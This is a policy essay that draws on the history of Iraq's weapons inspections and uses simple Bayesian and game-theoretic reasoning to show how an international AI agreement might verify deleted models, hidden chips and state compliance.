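The Iraq Survey Group could interview captured officials and visit any site, with no Iraqi government to obstruct it. In its 2004 report, the group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions. It also investigated 11 depots that analysts had linked to chemical weapons and found plausible ordinary explanations for the activity there.

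Even these searchers could not prove that nothing was left. Iraq had too many conventional munitions for them to examine every one. They judged that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons and probably its bulk biological agent, but lacked the evidence to document this fully. An Iraqi official had kept some bacterial seed stocks until 2003. *Examples of lessons learned* adds that the group did not think Iraq had adequately explained its VX programme.

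Iraq had also kept knowledge and equipment it could have used to restart its weapons programmes. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq could have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months. A former Iraqi expert thought it could have made significant quantities of nerve agent within two years if it could import the ingredients. The group believed that Saddam Hussein hoped to revive the programmes once sanctions ended.

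The WMD Commission (2005) told President Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It said this was mainly because they had collected too little good information, made serious errors in analysing it, and failed to explain how much of their analysis depended on assumptions.

The commission blamed analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq harden until they required proof that it had no weapons, though it did not blame them for the suspicion itself, given Iraq's history. Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss this as disinformation. When Iraq bought aluminium tubes of the same size and material as those in its declared rockets, most agencies still thought the tubes were for enriching uranium and treated the rocket explanation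 as a cover story. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in 2004 that analysts had assumed anything without absolute proof of destruction still existed.

There is less agreement about the role of politics. The commission found no evidence of political pressure on the assessments, and the analysts it interviewed denied yielding to any. Carnegie thought the sudden change in the estimates in 2002 suggested undue influence from policymakers but did not prove it. Analysts might not admit to such influence or even notice it, so their denials do not fully settle the question.

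The Security Council added to the confusion by making Iraq legally responsible for showing that it had disarmed. Iraq plainly failed to do so, which was a good reason to call it uncooperative but much weaker evidence that it had 500 tonnes of chemical agent. An AI agreement could likewise penalise a developer for losing its training logs without assuming that the developer is hiding a model.

### What finding nothing should change

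Probability theory gives a way to work out how far an unsuccessful search should reduce suspicion. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that a hidden programme exists, and *d* the chance that the search would find it if it did. Assume that the search never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a programme exists after the search finds nothing is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

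The numbers below are invented and are not estimates for Iraq.

| Probability before the search | Chance the search would find a programme | Probability after it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 43% |
| 60% | 90% | 13% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 47% |

An example with 100 countries illustrates the first result. Sixty of them have a hidden programme, and the search finds 30 of the programmes. It finds nothing in the other 70 countries, but 30 of those, or 43 per cent, have a programme.

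Two governments can therefore reason correctly from the same inspection report and still disagree, because they disagree about the evidence they had before the inspectors went in. After the weaker search, a government that had put the chance of a programme at 60 per cent would think one slightly unlikely, while a government that had put it at 90 per cent would still be fairly sure there was one.

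An analyst who thinks the other side can hide anything has in effect set *d* to zero, so a search that finds nothing can't change the analyst's conclusion. American analysts came close to this when they treated contrary evidence as more deception. Iraq had shown before 1991 that excellent concealment is possible, but an analyst who suspects it should explain how a programme of the suspected size could escape the search. A few vials of bacteria could fit in a refrigerator, but 500 tonnes of chemical agent would need factories, storage, transport and guards.

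### Why more of the same searches add little

If searches are independent, repeated failures to find a capability quickly lower the probability that it exists. If that probability starts at 60 per cent and each search has a 50 per cent chance of finding the capability if it exists, the probability falls to 43 per cent after one unsuccessful search, 27 per cent after two and 16 per cent after three.

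Repeated searches are rarely independent, though. Suppose inspectors work from a list of suspected sites, and that if a programme exists, there is a 50 per cent chance that its site is on the list. Even if they searched every listed site perfectly and found nothing, the probability that a programme exists would fall only to 43 per cent. Searching the same sites ten times would not lower it further, because the remaining doubt is about unlisted sites. More inspections would help only if inspectors chose some sites in another way, such as at random or from suppliers' records.

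More than 2,000 inspections since 1991 had found no large hidden stores. Conetta rightly thinks this should have increased confidence that Iraq was not hiding much. But many of those inspections were routine visits to known sites, so they were far weaker evidence than the same number of independent searches would have been.

Some of UNMOVIC's unsuccessful searches also tested specific claims by intelligence agencies. Blix reported that inspectors had found nothing banned at several suggested sites, although one tip did lead them to papers on laser enrichment of uranium in a private home. If a government is 90 per cent sure partly because of its intelligence, and its tips keep leading inspectors to the wrong places, it should become less sure of the rest of its intelligence. In the formula, it should lower *p* as well as allowing for the failed search.

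### Whether the inspections had worked

After the invasion, many people concluded that UN inspectors had correctly established that Iraq had no banned weapons and that Washington had ignored them. Busch and Pilat (2011) argue that this view overstates what inspectors can do and how much confidence they can provide, and that it leads people to draw the wrong lessons for later cases.

The inspectors' reports largely support Busch and Pilat on this point. UNMOVIC never told the Security Council that Iraq had disarmed. Three weeks after Blix said the 1,000 tonnes might exist, UNMOVIC's working document stated that usable mustard shells and bombs might remain in Iraq. The Iraq Survey Group needed an occupied country and captured officials to reach a firmer conclusion, and even then its findings had gaps. The nuclear inspectors could say more. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, reported no substantiated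 evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, but he also wrote that no verification programme could provide absolute guarantees.

The American estimates were still poor. UNMOVIC described its evidence accurately, including the parts it could not explain, and the intelligence agencies mostly did not. The inspections had also restricted what Iraq could build, which did not require proving that every old weapon was gone. It is therefore consistent to think that the inspections worked quite well and that they had not verified Iraq's disarmament by March 2003.

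### Deleted models

An AI agreement might require a developer to delete a model that is too dangerous to keep. Inspectors could watch the deletion and check the file's hash to confirm it was the right one, but they could not confirm that nobody had copied it earlier. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone.

A hidden copy of an AI model would also last longer than most of Iraq's VX. Conetta notes that some chemical and biological agents lose strength in storage. A stored model does not decay, though it may fall behind newer ones. Under an agreement that halts progress, it could remain among the most capable in the world.

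A government might not know that someone has kept a copy of an AI model. The Iraq Survey Group found two cases in which nuclear scientists had kept documents and technology, apparently on their own initiative, because they expected the enrichment work to resume. An engineer could keep a model for similar reasons. The government's declaration would then be sincere but false, and inspectors who found the copy would have trouble telling whether the government had been involved in hiding it.

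Even if every copy of the model were gone, the developer could train it again. It would need the data, the code, enough chips, and people who remembered how they had done it. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second per chip, 10,000 H100s could repeat a run of that size in about 12 days, 1,000 would take nearly four months, and 100 would take more than three years.

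Removing chips gives better assurance than deleting models because a developer cannot copy a chip as it can a model. Inspectors can also count chips as a shredder destroys them, much as UNSCOM counted the missiles it saw destroyed. They would still need a reliable starting total of chips.

The experience with VX also suggests that an agreement should forbid developers from deleting relevant models and records until inspectors have documented them. Otherwise, a developer that had trained an undeclared model might hurriedly delete it and its logs when the agreement came into force, to avoid embarrassment. Like Iraq, it would then be making a true claim without evidence. The agreement should treat secret deletion as a violation even if the deleted model was itself forbidden. Any penalty-free period for correcting declarations should also cover such models, or developers would have a reason to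 delete them first.

### Three standards of proof

Governments also have to decide whether to ask inspectors for proof that there is no violation anywhere, that there is none large enough to matter, or that none could mature before other states respond.

| Standard | How Iraq would have done in 2003 | What AI inspectors would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| No violation anywhere | Failed, because of old munitions, hidden seed stocks and missiles that flew too far | Nobody has kept a forbidden model, file or small group of chips |
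| None large enough to matter | Probably passed for chemical and biological weapons, though UNMOVIC could not confirm it | No hidden data centre or chip stock exceeds a stated size |
| None that could mature before others respond | Probably passed while monitoring continued | Any hidden project would need longer to succeed than others need to detect and stop it |

Inspectors in Iraq could never have met the first standard. Even the Iraq Survey Group, which had far more access than any treaty would give, did not meet it. Meeting it for AI would mean searching every drive in a country. A government that insists on this standard will find grounds for suspicion whatever the other side does.

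The second standard is more realistic because large projects are easier to find. In another invented example, suppose a large data centre and a small one are each 60 per cent likely to exist, and a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding the large one if it exists and a 10 per cent chance of finding the small one if it exists. If inspectors find neither, the probability that the large one exists falls to 13 per cent, but the probability that the small one exists falls only to 57 per cent. The search would therefore provide good evidence of compliance if the agreement covers only large data centres, but almost none if it covers small ones.

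The weakness of the second standard is that somebody has to decide what size matters. For AI, that size would need regular revision as algorithms improve, just as a compute threshold would.

Under the third standard, inspectors would spend less effort on reconstructing the past and more on watching for new activity. Whether Iraq had kept a little VX from 1990 would have mattered less if inspectors were there to notice a new VX plant. Conetta argued in April 2003, before the search for weapons had finished, that continued inspections and surveillance would have given early warning of any serious Iraqi attempt to rearm. UNMOVIC likewise suggested that stronger monitoring could compensate for issues that nobody could resolve.

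This standard also requires monitoring that, as Blix told the Council, would have no fixed end. Both the inspected state and the countries paying for the monitoring might tire of it. The standard depends on estimates of how fast a hidden project could advance and how long other states would take to act. For Iraqi mustard agent, the estimated time for a hidden project was three to six months. For a state with 10,000 hidden H100s and the code for a deleted model, it could be less than two weeks, so inspectors would have to find the chips before training began.

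An agreement on AI could combine the second and third standards. It would set a size below which inspectors do not have to rule out a hidden stock of chips, and require continuous monitoring of the large sites that could turn a hidden model into a threat. It should also specify what evidence would settle each kind of unresolved issue, and provide for extra monitoring where that evidence no longer exists.

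## Interpreting a state that appears to be hiding something

Iraq's unresolved issues looked worse because its officials acted as if they had something to hide. They blocked access to sites, coached witnesses and revised their stories for years after Iraq had destroyed its weapons stockpiles. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025) reports that President Bush later asked why Saddam Hussein would have risked a war he was almost certain to lose if he had no such weapons.

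Iraq's suspicious behaviour up to August 1995 is fairly easy to explain, because it was still hiding much of its past biological weapons programme and crates of documents. Its behaviour in later years is harder to explain, and researchers still disagree about it even though they now have captured recordings of Saddam's meetings and the statements of officials detained after the invasion.

### Bluffing to deter Iran

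Saddam may have wanted his enemies to think he still had the weapons. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's 2004 report, supports this explanation. Saddam believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980s, and that his chemical and biological weapons had kept the coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991. That March, his forces also dropped bombs filled with the nerve agent sarin on rebels in southern Iraq. He regarded Iran as his main enemy and worried that inspections would expose Iraq's weakness. In a June 2000 speech, he said Iraq could not give up its strategic weapons if its neighbours kept theirs. In custody, he said he had meant the speech to influence both Iran and the UN.

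The evidence that Saddam planned the ambiguity is weaker. Ali Hasan al-Majid, a senior adviser, said that Saddam did not want to look weak but never discussed deception as a policy. A former minister said Saddam never talked openly about bluffing. Many of these witnesses feared prosecution, and Saddam may have wanted people to remember him as a bluffer rather than as a ruler nobody believed. Pauly, who drew on the captured recordings, found no new evidence that Saddam planned the ambiguity. Iraq also officially maintained that it had no banned weapons, though Iran may not have believed it.

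Saddam's enemies at home may have been another audience. When he told his Revolutionary Command Council in late 2002 that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, many members were surprised. Their uncertainty about the weapons could have discouraged a coup. But Saddam told the council little in any case, and its members often heard on radio or television about decisions he had made in their name.

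The economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström showed in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008) that bluffing about weapons can be rational. In their model, a small power that may or may not have acquired weapons can keep a big power guessing by refusing inspections. The doubt alone gives the small power some protection, so it has less reason to pay for real weapons. Ambiguity can therefore reduce proliferation, though the big power remains unsure how much danger it faces.

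A simpler calculation, with invented figures, shows why doubt can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose a neighbour would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed Iraq and lose 40 by attacking an armed one. If the neighbour thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Iraq was armed, its expected gain and loss would be equal (0.8 × 10 = 0.2 × 40), so any stronger suspicion would deter it.

The theory assumes that a state could prove it was unarmed by admitting inspectors, and that weapons deter the opponent. Neither assumption fits Iraq well, because inspectors could not establish that it had nothing left, and it faced several opponents rather than one. Doubt about Iraq's weapons would deter a neighbour that feared what Iraq already had, but it would make a government that feared what Iraq might build later more likely to attack.

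### Keeping inspectors away from Saddam

Another explanation is that Iraq was protecting Saddam himself. Coe and Vaynman found that Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly where possible weapons work overlapped with his security, and some of the inspectors' equipment did collect intelligence for the United States. There is good evidence that Saddam's fear was sincere. He said he had used a telephone only twice since 1990, in case the United States located him. Drivers took ministers to meetings in cars with blacked-out windows and never told them where they were. In December 1996, would-be assassins seriously wounded Saddam's son Uday.

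After Hussein Kamel's defection, UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had hidden its weapons and asked to visit more military sites and palaces. According to a later CIA assessment that Pauly quotes, Iraqi leaders took this as proof that the inspections were a pretext for removing Saddam. That belief explains the disputes over palaces and security buildings well, but it does not explain why officials changed their accounts of VX or gave false dates for destroying warheads, since the truth about either would not have helped anyone find Saddam.

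### The cheater's dilemma

The recordings better support the view that Iraqi leaders expected to be punished for telling the truth. At a meeting in May 1995, Tariq Aziz advised Saddam to admit the biological programme, because the gap in Iraq's account made it hard for France and Russia to defend the country. Kamel advised him to stay silent about putting agents into weapons and to ask specialists how Iraq could explain the missing 17 tonnes.

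Sometimes the evidence that Iraq had disarmed would also have exposed an earlier lie. The CIA found after the invasion that Iraq had hidden records of how it used and destroyed its Scud propellant. The records would have helped to account for the propellant, but also shown that Iraq was making one of the propellant's ingredients before 1991. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes a passage from Gudrun Harrer's book about a filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had admitted having it, inspectors would only have asked what else it had left out.

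Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, develops this problem into a general argument. If Iraq denied past weapons work, the gaps in its account remained and so did the sanctions. If it disclosed more, it proved its earlier declarations false, which gave inspectors reason to suspect further lies, and the sanctions still remained. Iraqi leaders spent years trying to decide how much to reveal, although neither course was likely to get them what they wanted.

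Iraq's disclosures of August 1995 show how severe the dilemma can be. The CIA concluded in 2004 that Iraq had made a genuine attempt to come clean, while trying to save face, and had ended its major concealment efforts in 1995. But some of the new information, such as the extent of the work on biological bombs and warheads, surprised the inspectors and convinced many of them that Iraq was very good at deception. So they searched more aggressively, and Iraqi leaders learned to associate cooperation with more scrutiny.

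Braut-Hegghammer's argument also concerns what economists call principal-agent problems, in which a leader (the principal) depends on officials (his agents) who have their own interests and know things he does not. According to *Cheater's Dilemma*, the Belfer Center's summary of a seminar she gave, Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. They feared that even an authorised disclosure might anger him.

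*Regime Strategic Intent* gives several examples of how hard it was to reverse the policy of concealment. In 1991 Kamel said he would order scientists to hide evidence of the biological programme in their homes. In 1996 the leadership made weapons scientists sign a promise to hand over any such documents, with execution as a possible penalty. A scientist who still had papers at home had to judge whether it was safer to surrender or burn them. When the minister for military industry made his employees sign a similar statement in 1997, they gave up rooms full of documents. He passed these to the National Monitoring Directorate and did not know what it did with them.

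Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan reported that factory managers blocked inspectors in 2002 and 2003 because they thought Saddam wanted them to, although his policy had changed. Ramadan led the committee that dealt with the inspectors, but he had to guess how much authority he had, and finding Saddam to ask could take three days. Braut-Hegghammer writes that officials were still debating what to disclose and what to deny in the months before the invasion.

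Pauly thinks she puts too much of the blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In his view, a threat works only if the target believes that compliance will end the punishment, and American leaders gave Saddam good reason to doubt this. Saddam therefore had less and less reason to cooperate. Pauly accepts that his theory does not explain why Saddam let inspectors return in 2002, when he expected little in return.

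Braut-Hegghammer's argument considerably weakens the claim that the ambiguity was deliberate. If fear and disorganisation were enough to cause the obstruction, the obstruction is not evidence of a plan. In a recording from 1998, Saddam told his advisers that Iraq had no hidden weapons, "not even one screw", and complained that inspectors might spend another ten years on the last few issues. But he could have wanted sanctions lifted and still seen some advantage in Iran's uncertainty. The lies and secret destruction of weapons in 1991 probably created the doubts, and Saddam may have made some use of them later.

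### Why a strong state might attack without clear evidence

Officials in Washington used the same doubts to argue for war. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue that a rational government might attack because of such doubts. In their account, the Bush administration feared above all that Iraq would acquire nuclear weapons. Power would then have shifted greatly and rapidly, because the United States could no longer have threatened to overthrow Saddam. The administration expected a war against a non-nuclear Iraq to harm the United States far less than living with a nuclear one.

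In its simplest form, the reasoning is that the stronger state attacks if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the other state is secretly arming, *L* is what the stronger state would lose if it succeeded, and *C* is the cost of a preventive war. If *L* is 50 and *C* is 10, the stronger state attacks once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. With these invented figures, the level of suspicion that would just deter the neighbour in the earlier example would just provoke the stronger state. If *L* is 1,000, a suspicion of more than 1 per cent is enough. Debs and Monteiro see the invasion as an application of the "one per cent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, under which the United States should treat unlikely but catastrophic threats as certain.

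The weaker state can anticipate this calculation. Spaniel, another political scientist, summarises the result as a game in which each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. If the weaker state never armed, the stronger one would have no reason to attack, so the weaker one could arm safely. But if the weaker state always armed, the stronger one would always attack. Both states therefore have to be unpredictable, which means the stronger one sometimes attacks a weaker one that is not arming.

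If the cost of war, *C*, is the same whether or not the weaker state is arming, then in equilibrium the weaker state secretly arms with probability *C*/*L*, where *L* is the feared loss. With a war cost of 10 and a feared loss of 50, the weaker state arms 20 per cent of the time, so 80 per cent of attacks hit a state that is not arming. If the feared loss rises to 100, the weaker state arms only 10 per cent of the time, but 90 per cent of attacks are mistaken. This assumes that the stronger state learns nothing before it attacks. In Debs and Monteiro's full model, states act over time and receive information, and good enough information prevents both arming and war.

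They think the attacks of 11 September 2001 made war with Iraq more likely because American leaders lost confidence that intelligence agencies would spot a threat in time. North Korea had a real nuclear weapons programme, but it could have done enormous damage to the United States and its allies with conventional weapons, so a preventive war there would have been much more harmful than one in Iraq.

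Spaniel objects that uncertainty cannot explain why the United States invaded in March 2003. By mid-February, with 100,000 American troops in Kuwait, Iraq had begun to cooperate much more, and a government that wanted information would have let the inspectors continue. Inspections also make secret weapons work more expensive because the state cannot use its most convenient sites. Debs and Monteiro reply that Blix's reports remained ambiguous. They add that Washington might have gone to war even if it had known that Iraq had no programme that March, because it doubted it could detect a future one.

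This reply makes their theory less useful for judging the inspections, since no finding about Iraq's current weapons could then have removed the reason for war. Their emphasis on nuclear weapons is also a problem for their theory. ElBaradei's nuclear findings were much more reassuring than Blix's on chemical weapons, so a government concerned mainly with a nuclear Iraq should have taken some comfort from them.

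### Whether Washington wanted reassurance

Other scholars doubt that the United States invaded mainly because it feared Iraqi weapons. Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, divides the literature into two schools. The security school, which includes Debs and Melvyn Leffler, holds that the Bush administration sincerely feared an attack with weapons of mass destruction. The hegemony school, which includes Ahsan Butt, holds that the weapons were a pretext for a war to preserve and extend American dominance.

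Leffler points out that the administration made no serious move to overthrow Saddam in its first nine months, and that its attitude to risk changed after the September 11 attacks. Hakan Tunc adds that removing a minor rival like Iraq would not have altered the global balance of power. The hegemony school replies that officials had an incentive to describe their motives as defensive afterwards, and that several of them had favoured American primacy for years. Both schools rely heavily on the same few sources, because the government has released only a fraction of its documents. Stieb accepts that the motives could overlap, since leaders may seek dominance because they think it makes them safer.

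Some evidence in Pauly's account suggests that inspections could not have prevented the war. In March 2002 Bush reportedly told a group of senators, "we're taking him out." A year later he said privately that American forces would enter Iraq even if Saddam left. In *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, David Lake puts more weight on errors of judgement. As Debs and Monteiro summarise his argument, Washington ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its programmes, while Saddam misjudged American resolve and sent mixed signals to several audiences.

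An innocent state can, at least in principle, reassure a government that fears it is hiding weapons, but not one that wants to replace its leaders or make an example of it. Saddam believed he faced the second kind of government, and by 2002 he was probably right.

### Innocent and guilty causes of the same conduct

Inspectors usually cannot determine a leader's motives, but they can ask what else would be true if an explanation were correct. In the table below, "innocent" means that the state is not currently in violation, although it may well have lied about the past.

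| Conduct | Innocent cause | Guilty cause | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying records | Officials want to erase an embarrassing past | Officials want to hide what they have kept | Copies held by suppliers and banks; physical remains that match the stated date and place |
| Coaching witnesses | Officials fear that a mistake will bring punishment | Officials are hiding a current project | Private interviews about details nobody thought to rehearse |
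| Blocking a site | The site holds military, commercial or personal secrets | The site holds banned work | Sensors and cameras at the exits; whether the state also blocks similar sites with no link to weapons |
| Admitting things late | Leaders fear new penalties, or have only just found out | Leaders admit only what inspectors are about to discover | Whether the admission includes anything the inspectors could not have found |
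| Ordering staff to clear a site | Leaders want to remove leftovers that break the rules | Leaders want to move weapons before an inspection | The full text of the order; what staff did with the items afterwards |

According to OODA Loop's summary of an article in *Foreign Affairs*, American intelligence analysts in 2002 thought that internal Iraqi messages were about hiding weapons, when they were about complying with inspections.

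The documents from Kamel's farm show that genuine evidence can come with a false story. After Kamel fled, guards spent nearly two days burning the hidden papers and destroyed about a quarter of them. Then they received new orders to take the rest to the farm, so that Iraq could blame Kamel for hiding them. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as if somebody had thrown dirt over them. The documents were still genuine and extremely useful, and inspectors would have lost some of their best evidence if they had rejected them because Iraq's story was false.

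Suspicious conduct is weaker evidence of a violation the more often an innocent state would do the same. Suppose inspectors think a violation is 50 per cent likely, and that a guilty state would block access to a certain site nine times in ten. If an innocent state would block access only one time in ten, inspectors who are blocked should raise their estimate to 90 per cent. If an innocent state would do so eight times in ten, they should raise it only to 53 per cent. Blocked access to Saddam's palaces was closer to the second case, as is blocked access to a military data centre.

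### Why an innocent state might look guilty over AI

A state that is keeping to the limits in an AI agreement could still have reasons to obstruct inspectors. It might want to hide weakness, such as a shortage of working chips or a model that is further behind than its rival thinks. It might want to protect training methods that are worth billions of dollars to a company. Its data centres might contain evidence of another offence. A Chinese company that trained a permitted model on smuggled chips would have a strong reason to keep inspectors from reading the chips' serial numbers, much as Iraq hid the propellant records.

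Exaggeration could cause as much trouble as secrecy. Companies trying to impress investors, and governments trying to impress voters and rivals, may announce data centres or abilities that do not yet exist. A developer in Ajman announced finished steel structures before builders had completed the foundations. It was probably not trying to mislead an inspectorate, but an inspectorate that relied on the announcement might have looked for thousands of chips that nobody had installed.

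A government may not know the truth about its own programs either. *Regime Strategic Intent* describes how Iraqi officers overstated their units' readiness to Saddam, and how scientists won his support for weak projects by exaggerating them. One of these, a drone, never got beyond two prototypes. An AI laboratory director who has promised a breakthrough may likewise report success too early, or hide a safety failure from the ministry. The government would then make a false declaration in good faith, and a rival that intercepted the director's reports would be misled too.

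Inspectors can check many of these possibilities against chips, power records and test results, which do not depend on what officials believe. They will find it harder to tell whether a state is keeping an algorithm secret to protect a commercial advantage or to hide a prohibited project, because it would withhold the same files in either case.

### Deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them

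Mistakes of this kind would be especially dangerous if states were ready to attack each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any major power would sabotage a rival's project before letting the rival gain a decisive advantage through AI or risk losing control of a superintelligent system. It would use covert cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres. Since each side knows this, the paper argues, neither should try to race ahead.

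They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states make clear how a confrontation would escalate and build data centres far from cities.

An important weakness of the analogy is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack that everyone can see, while AI sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds. A state must therefore judge what its rival is doing and how close it is to succeeding. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states will find this progress much harder to observe than the proposal assumes. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that the threat would be reliable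 enough to deter.

The preventive war calculation gives another reason for concern. Suppose a state would lose 1 by launching a covert cyberattack and 100 if a rival built superintelligence. It would then attack if it saw just over a 1 per cent chance that the rival would build it. In the simple version of the game, where the state has no information about its rival, 99 per cent of attacks would hit projects that were not a threat. Real intelligence agencies have some information, which would reduce these errors. But states can more easily act on weak evidence when sabotage is deniable and they lose little by it.

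A mistaken cyberattack on a training run would do far less harm than a mistaken invasion, but whether the harm stayed small would depend on how the victim responded. Large training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and a nervous government on either side could mistake a broken cooling system for sabotage and retaliate.

Threats of sabotage also give an innocent state more reason to act in ways that look guilty. Pauly notes a common argument that asking Iraq to list its former weapons facilities was like asking it for a list of targets. A state that expects attacks on its data centres will want to bury them, scatter them or leave them off its declaration. Its rival will then know less about them and may become more suspicious. The threats also make bluffing riskier, because a government that exaggerates its progress for prestige could provoke the attack it wanted to deter.

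### Helping an innocent state show its innocence

Several measures could make it easier for a state to tell the truth, though none would have been certain to work in Iraq. The most useful is securing records at the start, because inspectors can use evidence gathered before a dispute without relying on the word of a state they already suspect. But a state will resist keeping records that also expose some other offence, as the propellant records did. The inspectorate would have to promise not to pass on evidence of matters outside the agreement, such as export-control violations, and some governments would refuse to be bound by that promise.

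The penalty-free period for correcting first declarations could be widened into an amnesty that covers projects a state stopped before the agreement began and the lies it told to conceal them. The amnesty should also protect individual officials, because a scientist with a forbidden file at home may fear his own government more than the inspectors. Iraq's government threatened to execute people who failed to hand over documents, but it might have recovered more by promising not to punish anyone who handed them over.

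An amnesty can remove the penalties for admitting a violation, but the admission will still make inspectors suspicious. The inspectors who learned about Iraq's biological warheads in 1995 were right to trust its other statements less. A dishonest state could also use an amnesty to give up an old project while hiding a better one. Inspectors should therefore verify whatever a state discloses. They should also give more credit for facts they could not have discovered themselves, because a state that admits only what they already know has done little to show that it has changed.

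Private channels could help with facts that are embarrassing but permitted. A state could tell a few senior inspectors that a famous data centre is half empty, or that its latest model failed. Saddam might have found it easier to prove that he was disarming if Iran could not see the results. But he would have had to trust the inspectors to keep the secret, and after 1996 American intelligence was using their equipment. In an agreement between the United States and China, each party most wants to hide its weakness from the other. An inspectorate could limit its reports to whether a state had complied, but the other side would have to accept that conclusion without seeing all the evidence.

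In private contacts between 1994 and 1998, senior Iraqis repeatedly told UNSCOM leaders Ekeus and Duelfer that Baghdad wanted a dialogue with Washington and could be its best friend in the region. They were offering a political bargain, which UNSCOM had no power to make. A confidential channel for AI disclosures would need people who could check a technical claim and formally close the issue. It would also need a deadline for telling the other parties about any suspected violation, or a state could use confidentiality to delay an investigation.

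To deal with disobedient or frightened officials, a government could simply give the inspectorate copies of its orders to data centre managers and name a senior official whom inspectors can telephone from a locked gate at any hour. If the official orders the manager to open the gate and the manager still refuses, the inspectors will know that the government has lost control of the site or is only pretending to cooperate. They can then ask the government to replace the manager and see whether it does.

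## Responding to a violation or an unresolved doubt

If a government refuses to replace an obstructive manager, inspectors can only report the refusal, and another body has to respond. In Iraq that body was the Security Council, which could keep the economic embargo in place or threaten force. Both measures became less effective as the Council members' aims diverged.

### The terms for ending the embargo

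The embargo began in August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* set different conditions for lifting different parts of it. Under paragraph 22, other countries could buy Iraqi oil again once the Council had approved a plan for compensating victims of the invasion and agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step in the resolution. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the restrictions on sales to Iraq every 60 days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", a much broader test.

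Duelfer recalls in *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* that the Council linked the end of the oil embargo to a positive report from the inspectors. UNSCOM's and the IAEA's reports were the main evidence of disarmament, but paragraph 22 also required the Council's agreement, which any of the five permanent members could veto whatever the inspectors had found.

### What American officials said about sanctions

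On 20 May 1991, before UNSCOM had carried out its first inspection, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would lift sanctions only if Iraq complied with every provision of the UN resolutions. In reply to a reporter's question, he added that he did not want to lift them "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power" (Public Papers of the Presidents, *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany*, 1991).

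On the same day, an energy newsletter reported that Britain had also taken this position (MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991)). Two days later, Secretary of State James Baker told Congress much the same thing. Fletcher and Theodoulou (1991), in *Baker Says Sanctions Must Stay as Long*, pointed out that this position went beyond the ceasefire terms.

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright made the most explicit statement in *Policy Speech on Iraq* (Albright, 1997), where she rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons of mass destruction. She said Iraq had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with all the Council's resolutions, and that "the evidence is overwhelming that Saddam Hussein's intentions will never be peaceful". She added that a change of government could lead to a change in American policy. The next day, Iraq's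 ambassador quoted paragraph 22 to the Council in *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (Government of Iraq, 1997). He had a good legal point on the oil embargo, because the paragraph did not mention Iraq's intentions.

In November 1997, during a dispute over American inspectors, President Bill Clinton said Saddam had ensured that sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts". This is his best-known remark on the Iraq sanctions, but it is milder in context, because he explained moments later that the United States could never agree to ease them while Iraq was out of compliance (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico*, 1997).

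An invented example shows how such statements weaken the incentive to confess. Suppose Iraq's leaders put the benefit of ending the oil embargo at 100 and the harm from a full confession (lost weapons, embarrassment and new suspicion) at 30. Confessing would be worthwhile only if it had more than a 30 per cent chance of ending the embargo. Each statement that sanctions would outlast disarmament lowered that chance.

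The statements cannot explain Iraq's first lies, because Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme in April 1991, a month before Bush spoke. Iraq still had some hope in 1995, when Tariq Aziz was trying to trade disclosures for an end to sanctions. Nobody can be sure that Washington would have vetoed an end to the embargo if Iraq had given the Council a complete and credible account, because Iraq never did.

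### From united threats to air strikes

In the early years, the Security Council's members generally united in support of the inspectors. In September 1991 Iraq released the inspectors it had been holding in a Baghdad car park, and in late July 1992, under threat of military action, it let a team into the Agriculture Ministry. In January 1993 French aircraft joined American and British aircraft in bombing Iraq, partly because Iraq had blocked UNSCOM's flights.

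By 1996 the governments disagreed about how hard to press Iraq. When Ekeus negotiated special procedures for entering sensitive sites that June, the United States and some of its allies complained that he had made a concession, according to a forum report from The Washington Institute, an American think tank. Other permanent members of the Security Council grew uneasy about UNSCOM's tough approach to Iraqi concealment and about the prospect of American military action.

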